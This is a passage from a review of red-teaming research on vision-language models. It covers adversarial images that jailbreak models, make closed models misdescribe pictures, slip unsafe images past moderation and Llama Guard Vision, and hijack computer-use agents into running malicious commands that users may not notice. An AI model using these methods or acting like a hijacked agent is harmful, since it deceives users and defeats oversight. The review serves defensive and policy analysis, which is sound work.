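With only 40 instructions, most of these differences could be chance. The gradient therefore did little for the final success rate on this model, but it did save effort. Guan and colleagues allowed themselves 50,000 runs of the model, and in a related test, preparing an image took 10 to 30 hours, depending on the model.

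Those runs took place on their own computer, where nobody was counting them. A company that hosts a model could notice tens of thousands of nearly identical pictures and stop accepting them. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) similarly says that an earlier query-based attack needed too many queries to be of much use in practice.

The attack also needed more than the black-box access most customers have. It used the exact probability that the model would produce certain sentences, whereas a chat service normally returns only the answer. The comparison therefore understates how much an attacker would gain from having a hosted model's weights.

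### Measuring how well open models resist

Sometimes an attacker just wants a model to give wrong answers, as when sabotaging a system that sorts photographs. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested this kind of attack on two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They asked each model 500 questions about photographs, then used its gradient to alter the photographs and asked again.

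| Perturbation budget | LLaVA-1.5, correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama resisted better because its score fell by at most about 10 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by 36. But Llama's starting score was suspiciously low. Meta reports 75.2% on the full set of questions, and the team thinks its own set-up probably caused most of the difference. Because Llama got most answers wrong before the attack, it had fewer correct answers to lose. At a budget of 16/255, Llama did slightly worse in proportion, losing 15% of its correct answers to LLaVA's 12%. Llama's advantage appears only at budgets so large that anyone would notice the changes to the image.

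The attack may also have been weak. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so a thorough attack should do at least as much damage at the higher limit. But Llama's score rose from 33.0% to 37.4%, though the margin of error is three to four points. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the photograph entirely, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly.

Some of those questions were probably easy to guess without the picture. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that VLMs appeared robust on a science test that could often be answered from the text alone. The 2025 comparison is good evidence that barely visible changes reduce both models' accuracy, but it doesn't show which model is more robust.

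Publishing a safety filter's weights exposes the filter in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's own tests of Llama Guard Vision, a downloadable model that checks pictures and text for harmful content. Adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

### Attacks that need only the encoder

An attacker may not need the whole model. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) used only the vision encoder, without access to the language model. This matters because many VLMs use CLIP or SigLIP, whose weights are public, as their vision encoder.

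Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Random Starts* how much the resources needed for such attacks have fallen. The methods they studied alter a picture until several public encoders give it features like those of a different picture. The encoders are surrogate models, which an attacker can inspect and uses in place of a model they can't. The team then had six recent open-weight VLMs, whose weights the attack had not used, describe the altered pictures. An attack counted as successful if another AI model judged the description close enough to that of the picture being imitated.

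The strongest existing method started from random noise and needed 300 rounds of gradient calculations to reach 61.6%. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network on about 50,000 pairs of pictures to supply a better starting point. From that starting point, 50 rounds were enough to reach 63.4%. The network's output alone reached 54.9% with about a hundredth of the computation.

The savings were smaller on unfamiliar material. The network alone succeeded 42.8% of the time on kinds of objects missing from its training, and 20.7% of the time on a separate collection of photographs. The perturbation budget mattered even more. These results used a budget of 16/255. When the team halved it to 8/255, the strongest existing method succeeded only 22.5% of the time, or 25.4% with the better starting point.

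Efficient ways to make adversarial images are useful for defence as well as attack. Shahgir and colleagues present their work partly as a way to protect pictures from automated scraping, and that protection also requires altering large numbers of pictures. But a method efficient enough to protect a photo library is also efficient enough to alter every picture in an online shop.

### Private models built on public ones

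Many companies fine-tune a public VLM on their own data and keep the result private. Outsiders lack the fine-tuned model's weights but may have those of its base model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested how much the base model's weights help an attacker. They fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on 3,927 examples meant to make the models safer, then attacked the fine-tuned models with images prepared using only the originals.

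Ordinary image jailbreaks often failed after fine-tuning. On the larger model, they worked 85% to 99% of the time before fine-tuning and 41% to 71% of the time after the team fine-tuned only the language model. They never worked when the fine-tuning had also changed the vision encoder. A company that ran only this test might conclude that fine-tuning the whole model had made it safe.

Fine-tuning usually changes the encoder only slightly, so an attack built on the base model can still work against a private derivative. Wang and colleagues searched for images that work on many slightly different versions of the base model, hoping that the derivative would resemble some of them. Against fully fine-tuned models, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time on the larger model size and 96.4% on the smaller.

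The attacker also controlled the wording of the request, and without the added wording the success rate on the larger model fell to 17.7%. An answer counted as a success if it opened with a set phrase of agreement and contained no typical words of refusal, whether or not the rest was harmful. But in a separate test without the added wording, the image alone raised the share of toxic continuations from 15% to 58%. The derivative had clearly inherited a weakness, even if 86.5% overstates the danger from an image alone.

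However, the images worked poorly on models from other families and even on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. An attacker therefore has to know or guess which base model a company used, and existing images may stop working if the company switches to a new base. The study's fine-tuning sets were small (the largest had 205,000 examples), and heavier training might change a model enough to make the images less effective.

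Wang and colleagues also measured how much harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. When they trained only the language model on the larger dataset, which was meant for general use rather than safety, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%.

### Agents that act on what they see

A wrong description is more dangerous when software acts on it. Computer-use agents take screenshots, have a VLM decide what to do next, and then click, type or run programs. An attacker who gets a picture onto the screen can therefore try to control the computer without contacting the agent.

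Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested this at the University of Oxford with agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision in a simulated Windows environment. They altered part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post, covering about a seventh of the screen. They wanted the model to write a short program that would either overload the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

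An image prepared for one request and one screen always worked in that situation. It often worked when the user asked for something else, but never when the screen looked different. The team then prepared images using 12 requests and 12 screens together. These images worked on new requests and new screens every time when the model always chose its most likely words, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose more randomly.

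The images also had to work in ordinary use. In one test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site on its own before it came across the picture, and the attack worked 38% to 67% of the time on unfamiliar screens. Replacing the program that labels buttons and text for the agent lowered the rate to between 24% and 98%, depending on the image and settings.

All these attacks needed the VLM's weights, though the attacker didn't have to know the user's request, the exact screen or, in some tests, the labelling program. One image worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision because the team had used all three to prepare it, but it failed on a fourth they had left out.

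Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat is serious even at low success rates, because if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, one success in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. But this calculation should count only people who come across the image and whose agents run a model it was prepared for.

Success rates are lower in more realistic tests. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put attack images on web pages they controlled and tested them on agents using five open-source or publicly available models. The full attack succeeded in 20.3% of 600 cases. In some of the successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then went back to the user's task, so a user who checked only the finished work might not notice the attack.

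### Removing the safeguards from one's own copy

People who run an open-weight model themselves don't need an adversarial image to misuse it, because they can change the model. Image jailbreaks are therefore mainly a threat to services the attacker doesn't run, including those built on open weights.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, though they give no separate count for VLMs. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, since everyone else can download the result. The original developer can't recall those copies, and people who wanted the safeguards gone have no reason to install a later repair. Casper and colleagues also write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

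## Whether attacks prepared on open models work on closed ones

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can calculate a gradient on GPT, Claude or Gemini without the company's permission. But an attacker can prepare an image on a public model and then use it on a closed one, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks that make a model describe something that isn't in the image now work on many commercial models more often than not, but image jailbreaks have mostly failed on every model except the ones used to make them.

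### Making a commercial model describe the wrong picture

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested the first kind of attack on 17 models. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) They paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated one, say a harbour with a plate of pasta. They then altered the first photo, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, until five public models gave it features close to those of the second. Three of the five were versions of CLIP. The others were DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on pictures without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small open-weight VLM.

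Most earlier attacks compared one overall summary of each picture. Jia and colleagues also compared groups of patches, so that parts of the harbour took on the features of parts of the pasta dish. While preparing the image, they kept changing the brightness and tint of their working copies, which made the result depend less on how one particular encoder handles colour. In a smaller test on six commercial models, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% without the changes in brightness and tint.

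To score the attack, the team asked each target model to describe the altered harbour image and the real pasta image in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

On average the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on six open-weight models, 75.0% on six commercial models, and 66.7% on five newer commercial models that the team tested in August 2026.

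| Company | First six commercial models | Newer models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

These rates are far above chance. Chain of Attack, a method from 2025, scored 0.1% on the first six commercial models with the same pairs and the same judge, so unrelated photographs almost never pass the test by accident. But the successes were still imperfect imitations. The average rating on those six models was 0.60 over all pairs, so the successes averaged at most 0.80, even assuming every failure scored zero.

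Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by trying several values on the first six commercial models and keeping those that worked best. An attacker with an ordinary account could do the same, but the 75.0% partly reflects this feedback from the targets. They did not use the five newer models to choose the settings, so 66.7% is a better estimate of how well the images work on an unfamiliar model.

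The test favoured the attacker in other ways too. The pictures were only 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than a single tile in AMALIA-VL, and the team sent them to the models as digital files, without printing and photographing them first. The models also only had to write a short caption. A user who asks a specific question, such as how many boats are in the harbour, might notice sooner that something is wrong, although later work suggests that other questions are not much safer.

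### Newer models and stronger attacks

Developers replace commercial models every few months, so a success rate can soon be out of date. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that attacked fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-VL, tested successive versions under the same conditions in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 60.8% on GPT-5.4. The rate also fell on Google's models, from 81.3% for Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% for Gemini 3.1, but it rose from 69.2% for Claude 4.6 to 76.5% for Claude 4.7, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to fool.

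In November 2026, Shahgir and colleagues ran the same attack on an even newer generation of models, using the same five public models as surrogates. Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of whether resistance is improving.

| Target | Tested by May 2026 | Tested by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 31.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.7: 76.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 69.1% |
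| Google | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% | Gemini 4 Argon: 45.5% |
| Average of six open-weight models | 87.7% | 72.6% |

The November study used different photographs, a different judge and a different set of six open-weight models. Some of the fall therefore probably comes from a harder test, which would explain why the open-weight average also dropped by 15 points. The rates fell by only seven points for Anthropic's models, but by 29 for OpenAI's and 25 for Google's, so those two companies' models have probably become more resistant.

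Shahgir and colleagues started the attack from their trained network's output, as described in the previous section, which raised the November rates to 36.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates were lower on a separate collection of photographs, at 17.3%, 49.6% and 36.1%. None of the studies in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November.

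The attacks have been improving too. Three teams attacked GPT-5.4 with the same budget and similar photographs, which makes their results useful to compare. In the test by Jia and colleagues, M-Attack, a well-known method from 2025, succeeded 21.9% of the time, while their own method reached 67.2%. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reached 77.2% with only three public CLIP encoders. Their conditions may have been slightly easier, since M-Attack also did better in their test (29.1%), but this doesn't account for most of the gain.

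Most earlier attacks relied on the features that an encoder produces in its final layer. Nie and colleagues used several of the later layers and the text half of CLIP as well. Over ten models that they call commercial, the average success rate was 77.1%, compared with 81.7% over 14 older or more widely used ones. (Their commercial group includes Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which they elsewhere list as open-weight models.)

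Success still depends heavily on the perturbation budget. On six of those models, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 81.4% of the time at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% when the model answered at once and 70% when it reasoned at length, and one altered picture fooled the model only when it reasoned.

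An attacker who can query the target while preparing an attack may do slightly better than one who can't. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered different parts of a picture to see which most affected a model's description, then concentrated their alterations on those parts. When they used an open-weight model for this step and never queried the target beforehand, the attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they queried the target itself, the highest rate was 97%. These are best results, not averages, but the small difference suggests that querying the target beforehand helps an attacker little. Without those queries, a company that monitors for suspicious series of them could not detect the preparation.

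### Beyond captions

A picture prepared to produce a wrong caption can also make a model answer other questions wrongly. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about photographs, such as an object's colour or the number of people present. Accuracy averaged 60.7% on the originals and 16.1% on the altered versions, which the team had not prepared for those questions.

The same has happened with images prepared for an even simpler task. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) made images to fool a classifier, which only chooses a label, and tested them on open VLMs that use CLIP or a related encoder. In the best attack, the attacker's chosen object appeared in about 30% of captions for ordinary pictures and 41% for infrared ones.

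A wrong description could do the most direct harm in moderation, where many websites could use a VLM to check whether an uploaded picture is violent or sexual. Nie and colleagues took pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images for testing such checks, and altered them so that models would mistake them for harmless scenes. On average over four categories, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered pictures. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models described one altered violent picture as people walking near a wall.

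This result makes the distinction between misdescription and jailbreaking less reassuring. The model still has its safety training and would probably reject the picture if it recognised the contents, but it applies its rules to the wrong scene. The test covered only the models, though, and a real website may also rely on user reports, account histories and other filters.

### Cleaning pictures before the model receives them

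Small alterations are fragile, so a developer can try to remove them by processing every picture before it reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on the first six commercial models, using 100 pairs per model.

| Treatment of the picture | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer levels of colour | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that keeps edges (total-variation minimisation) | 73.7% |
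| ComDefend, a trained compression program | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one among its neighbours | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained program that reconstructs the picture | 58.7% |

The six treatments lowered the success rate to 68.8% on average. The rate without treatment is higher than the 75.0% from the main test because it was measured on only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, which were apparently easier. Two older attacks also did about ten points better on these 100 pairs than on the full set.

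The newer attack survived cleaning better than the two older ones, losing about a fifth of its successes while they lost 28% and 33%. This may be a side effect of preparing the image under many levels of brightness and tint, since an alteration that survives those changes is also more likely to survive compression.

Even the best of the six treatments left more than half of the attacks working. Stronger filtering would presumably stop more of them, but it would also remove small print and fine texture that the model needs. An attacker who expects a particular treatment can include it while preparing the image, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

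### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues from Stanford, Anthropic and other institutions tried to transfer image jailbreaks between models and mostly failed (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, 2024). They tested more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most of the models belonged to Prismatic, a family of research models that combine different encoders, language models and training data, so the team could change one component at a time.

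They started with pairs of harmful requests and detailed answers, then used gradients to search for one image that

maximises the product of *p*ₘ(*answerₙ* | *requestₙ*, *image*) over all pairs *n* and all attacked models *m*,

where *p*ₘ is the probability that model *m* gives the answer. Afterwards they tried the image with new requests. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers were harmful and also useful to someone with bad intentions, which rules out answers that merely begin with "Sure".

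The team first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image worked on the model it was made to attack after fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had had safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

Attacking several models at once often produces images that transfer better, so the team next prepared images on three groups of eight VLMs each. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and took about as many steps to find as an image for a single model. The images again failed on models outside the group.

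Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions where transfer ought to be easy. They compared models that started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed only in what was done to them afterwards. The scores are Claude 3 Opus's ratings of how harmful and useful the answers were.

| Target model | Score without attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | about 15–30% | about 87.5% |
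| Same starting parts, trained on additional data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same starting parts, but with the connector trained alone first | – | no transfer |

Images that the team prepared on eight such close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target as on the relatives themselves. The exception was again the model whose developers had first trained the connector alone. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between models that are "highly similar", though Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of the term. The Qwen2-VL attack in the previous section fits this pattern, since it worked on fine-tuned copies of the attacked model but poorly on other model families.

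The paper does not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. The team lacked the resources to try more sophisticated methods, and wrote that other search methods might have changed the results. A second group, led by Javier Rando, independently reached the same negative result in 2024. Since then, researchers have reported partial successes with image jailbreaks on some older commercial models.

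The finding also covers only images made with gradients. Someone can instead write a harmful request in large letters inside a picture. Any model that can read text in images can read the request, and whether it complies depends on its safety training.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may offer too much freedom, since a picture has far more possible versions than a text prompt. The search can therefore always find an image that exploits some peculiarity of the attacked models, even eight at once, without having to find a weakness that all VLMs share.

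This can't be the whole explanation, because the photographs that Jia and colleagues altered did transfer. Even a perturbation budget of 16/255 allows far more versions of a photograph than there are of any text attack.

### A proof with two networks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that an attack can transfer to other models if it changes the input, but usually can't if it changes the numbers a model computes internally. They prove this for a simple case.

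Imagine a network that turns an input *x* into a list of *H* features, φ(*x*), and combines them into one score using a list of weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A second network has the same features in rotated form, ψ(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), where *Q* is a rotation. Its weights are rotated to match, *v* = *Q*ᵀ*w*. The two rotations cancel out, so the networks give the same score to every input:

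*g*(*x*) = *v* · ψ(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

If an attacker changes the input by δ, then *g*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x* + δ), whatever δ is. The attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change *d* directly to the features. The first network's score changes by *w* · *d*, while the second's changes by *v* · *d* = *w* · (*Qd*). If the attacker may use only a change of a certain length, the best choice on the first network is to point *d* in the direction of *w*. The share of the effect that carries over is then

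*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / (*w* · *w*) = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version *Qw*. A rotation that leaves *w* where it was gives *R* = 1, and one that turns it by a right angle gives *R* = 0.

Suppose two networks each have two features and measure how much a picture resembles a dog. The first network stores this measurement in feature 1, and the second stores it in feature 2. Increasing feature 1 in both networks raises only the first network's dog score. Painting a more convincing dog into the picture raises both scores.

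Real networks have many more features, and a random rotation almost never leaves *w* near its old direction. *R* then behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of all *H* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*H*, and the coordinates themselves are small when *H* is large. Gupta and colleagues show that

average of |*R*| ≈ √(2 / π*H*), and the chance that |*R*| ≥ *t* is at most 2*e*^(−(*H* − 1)*t*² / 2).

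With 1,024 features, the average is √(2 / 3,217) ≈ 0.025, so about 2.5% of the effect carries over. The chance that as much as a tenth carries over is at most 2*e*^(−5.115), or 1.2%. In half of cases *R* is negative, so the change pushes the second network in the wrong direction.

The accompanying experiments were consistent with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, identical except for their random starting values. Altered pictures that fooled one usually fooled the others, but changes to one classifier's internal features rarely had an effect when applied to the others. They also attacked language models by adding made-up lists of numbers before the text, where the model normally receives tokens. These attacks mostly failed when tried on independently developed models with the same number of features.

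The attacks did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. The team measured how closely two models' features aligned, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models, as expected from the formula for *R*.

### Whether the proof explains the difference

However, misdescription attacks and image jailbreaks both alter pixels, which are part of a VLM's input. Taken literally, the proof implies that both kinds of attack transfer.

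Gupta and colleagues avoid this by treating text as the real input of a VLM. The language model receives a picture only after the encoder and connector have processed it, so they regard altering a picture as closer to an internal change. In their tests, text jailbreaks transferred between Prismatic models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. But if every altered picture were an internal change, attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture should also fail on other models, and they don't. The distinction between inputs and internal features therefore can't separate the two attacks by itself.

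*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into two steps. The alteration must first change the features that the target's encoder produces. That change must then persist through the connector and the language model and alter the answer.

For misdescription, both steps may be fairly easy. The attacker makes the harbour's features similar to those of a real picture of pasta, and a rotation doesn't affect similarity. If *a* and *b* are the features of two pictures and *Q* is a rotation, the angle between *Qa* and *Qb* is the same as the angle between *a* and *b*. So if two encoders differed only by a rotation, a harbour that resembled pasta in one would also resemble it in the other. The second step requires nothing more from the attacker, because every connector has learned to pass on the features of pasta.

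Nie and colleagues found some evidence that encoders agree in this way. They gave 1,000 pictures to two CLIP encoders and two open VLMs and used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly the models arranged them. The later layers of the CLIP encoders matched those of the VLMs fairly well, in some cases better than the final layers did. This measure ignores rotations, so it would give the two networks in the proof a perfect score of 1 even though internal changes hardly transfer between them. It is therefore a poor guide to internal attacks, although it is suitable for misdescription. Nobody outside the companies can apply it to GPT or Gemini.

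To make a jailbreak image, an attacker searches for any features that push the language model towards complying, and these need not resemble the features of any possible photograph. Training leads different VLMs to respond similarly to pasta, but nothing in it makes them respond similarly to such artificial features.

Several results suggest that the connector prevents jailbreaks from transferring. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even between VLMs whose encoders had the same weights. Such encoders produce the same features from an image, so whatever stops the jailbreak must come after the encoder. Training the connector alone first was also enough to block transfer between models that started with the same parts. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of their VLMs had similar features just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and prepared the features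 for the language model directly, the jailbreaks did transfer.

This account is still a conjecture. A proper test would prepare both kinds of image on the same public models, with the same budget, and try them on the same targets. The existing studies differ in almost every respect. Jia and colleagues altered photographs slightly and used mainly encoders, while Schaeffer and colleagues attacked whole VLMs and counted whole answers. One study dates from 2026 and the other from 2024.

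The difference in dates could matter more than the theory. Two misdescription attacks from 2025, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same commercial models where Jia and colleagues reached a 75.0% success rate. Someone who tried only those two might have concluded that misdescription doesn't transfer either. The failure of one method in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that image jailbreaks prepared with better methods would fail too.

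VLMs also agree less than the rotation argument assumes. Zhang and colleagues marked the 20% of each picture that mattered most to each model, then divided the area marked for both models in a pair by the area marked for either. LLaVA-1.5 and a large CLIP encoder scored 0.112, when two areas chosen at random would score 0.111, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model of the same size. Such maps may not reliably show what a model uses, but if they are right, attacks that make models misdescribe pictures transfer even between models that rely on different parts of the picture.

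### What keeping weights closed can prevent

Jia and colleagues made GPT-5.6 describe the wrong picture more than half the time without access to its weights. A developer that withholds its weights is therefore still exposed to attacks prepared on encoders that others have published. These attacks also take little computing power. Nie and colleagues needed about four minutes per picture on one gaming graphics card.

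Restricting new open-weight VLMs would do little about this. Copies of CLIP are on so many computers that nobody could recall them. Adding more surrogates also helps attackers less and less. On six models, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 60.0% of the time with one CLIP encoder, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Releasing one more VLM with a familiar encoder therefore probably adds little risk of misdescription.

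It could be larger if the new model shared parts with a closed one. Outsiders generally don't know how much the open and closed models of Google, Meta or Alibaba have in common. An open model with the same encoder as a closed product would probably be a better surrogate for it than CLIP is.

Shared parts would matter even more for jailbreaks. On the evidence so far, withholding weights gives real protection against image jailbreaks, which nearly always succeed when the attacker has the model's weights but nearly always fail when the attacker has only unrelated models. That protection could disappear if the attacker had several models closely related to the closed one, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in their last experiment. A company that wants to release one model and protect another could train their connectors separately, although nobody has tested this on commercial models.

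Secrecy also doesn't explain why some closed models are much easier to fool than others. Using the same pictures and attack, Shahgir and colleagues misled Claude Opus 5.5 about twice as often as GPT-6.1 Sol. The attack succeeded less often on one of the open-weight models they tested, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision (57.3%), than on Claude (72.1%).

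## How open and closed models compare in safety tests and defences

In tests of how well closed and open-weight VLMs resist harmful requests and images altered to fool them, a closed model usually ranks first, but some open-weight models do better than other closed ones.

### Tests that use images

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro …* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues compared four closed models with one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. They first sent each model 4,852 harmful requests with pictures, such as hateful memes, without trying to trick it. They then sent 8,138 requests with pictures that other researchers had designed to get round refusals. In a separate text-only test, they used 30 jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. Another AI model, Qwen3Guard, judged whether the answers were safe, and a refusal normally counted as safe.

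| Model | Weights | Safe answers, plain requests with images | Safe answers, jailbreaks with images | Safe answers, text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 92.1% | 97.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | open | 83.3% | 78.9% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 82.5% | 75.4% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | closed | 72.0% | 58.7% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | closed | 68.0% | 68.3% | 46.4% |

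Qwen3-VL came second in both image tests, but its lead over Gemini depends on how the scores are averaged. Ma and colleagues gave each collection of requests the same weight, although the collections range in size from 167 to 5,040. If every request counted equally, Gemini would lead on plain requests by 81.5% to 80.0%, and the two would tie at about 80% on the jailbreaks.

Every model did worse on the text attacks, and Qwen3-VL fell behind both Gemini and Grok. The most effective text attacks adapted to the model's replies over several turns. No model withstood all 30 methods on more than 6 of the 100 requests. Ma and colleagues left out image attacks that repeatedly query the target, because preparing them is slow and unreliable. They expect GPT-5.2 to resist those as well, but its score of 54.3% on text is a reason to doubt this.

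Results can also change from one version of a model to the next. Professional testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half of them with pictures, and tried them on two generations of four model families. In the newer generation, Mistral's open-weight Pixtral Large gave harmful answers to 50% of the prompts with pictures and 60% of those without. The rates were about 35% for Qwen Omni, 27% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with little difference between the two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, and refused less often. The published figures for the size of the increase in harmful answers are inconsistent. Pixtral improved but remained the least safe family.

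### Harm that arises only in combination

A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless, but together they may mean that the user is thinking of suicide. *VLSU*, a 2026 paper from Apple by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, tests whether models recognise such combinations, using 8,187 pairs of real pictures and written queries. Human annotators rated the picture, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs touch on a harmful subject without any intent to cause harm, such as a violent historical picture with a question about which period it shows. Models should answer these queries.

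Models correctly classified picture and text pairs about 90% of the time when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when the picture and the text were each safe alone but unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the picture and the text correctly on their own, so a better vision encoder would not have prevented those errors.

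One of the collections that Ma and colleagues used also consists of such combinations, yet all five models gave safe answers to at least 87% of it. The judge, Qwen3Guard, may explain part of the difference. It reads only text, so it cannot recognise an answer that is harmful because of what the picture shows. If a model replies to the rooftop message that it is good to try new things, the reply looks harmless without the picture.

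Palaskar and colleagues tested eight closed and nine open-weight models and scored how well they separated unsafe pairs from the rest:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pairs that the model flags. Human annotators scored 91, closed models averaged 68.5 and open-weight models averaged 60.1. The whole difference between closed and open-weight models came from those that reason at length before answering. The six closed reasoning models averaged 71.6, while the two open ones, which are small, averaged 52.6. Among the other models, the seven open-weight ones averaged 62.2 and the two closed ones 59.1.

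The F1 scores also show a problem with older safety tests, many of which contain only unsafe examples. The open-weight GLM-4.1V scored 99.8 on one of these but 51.9 on VLSU, where a program that called every pair unsafe would score 49, so it was apparently flagging almost everything. The percentages from Ma and colleagues have the same limitation, since a model that refused every request would appear almost perfectly safe.

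### Tests of Grok, Gemini and GLM

Two widely reported tests from summer 2026 were mainly about text. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested only closed models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random variants and had an experienced tester assemble 500 more. Some variants turned text into a picture, but none tested whether a model understood a photograph. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

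| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. Even so, keeping weights closed does not guarantee strong safeguards.

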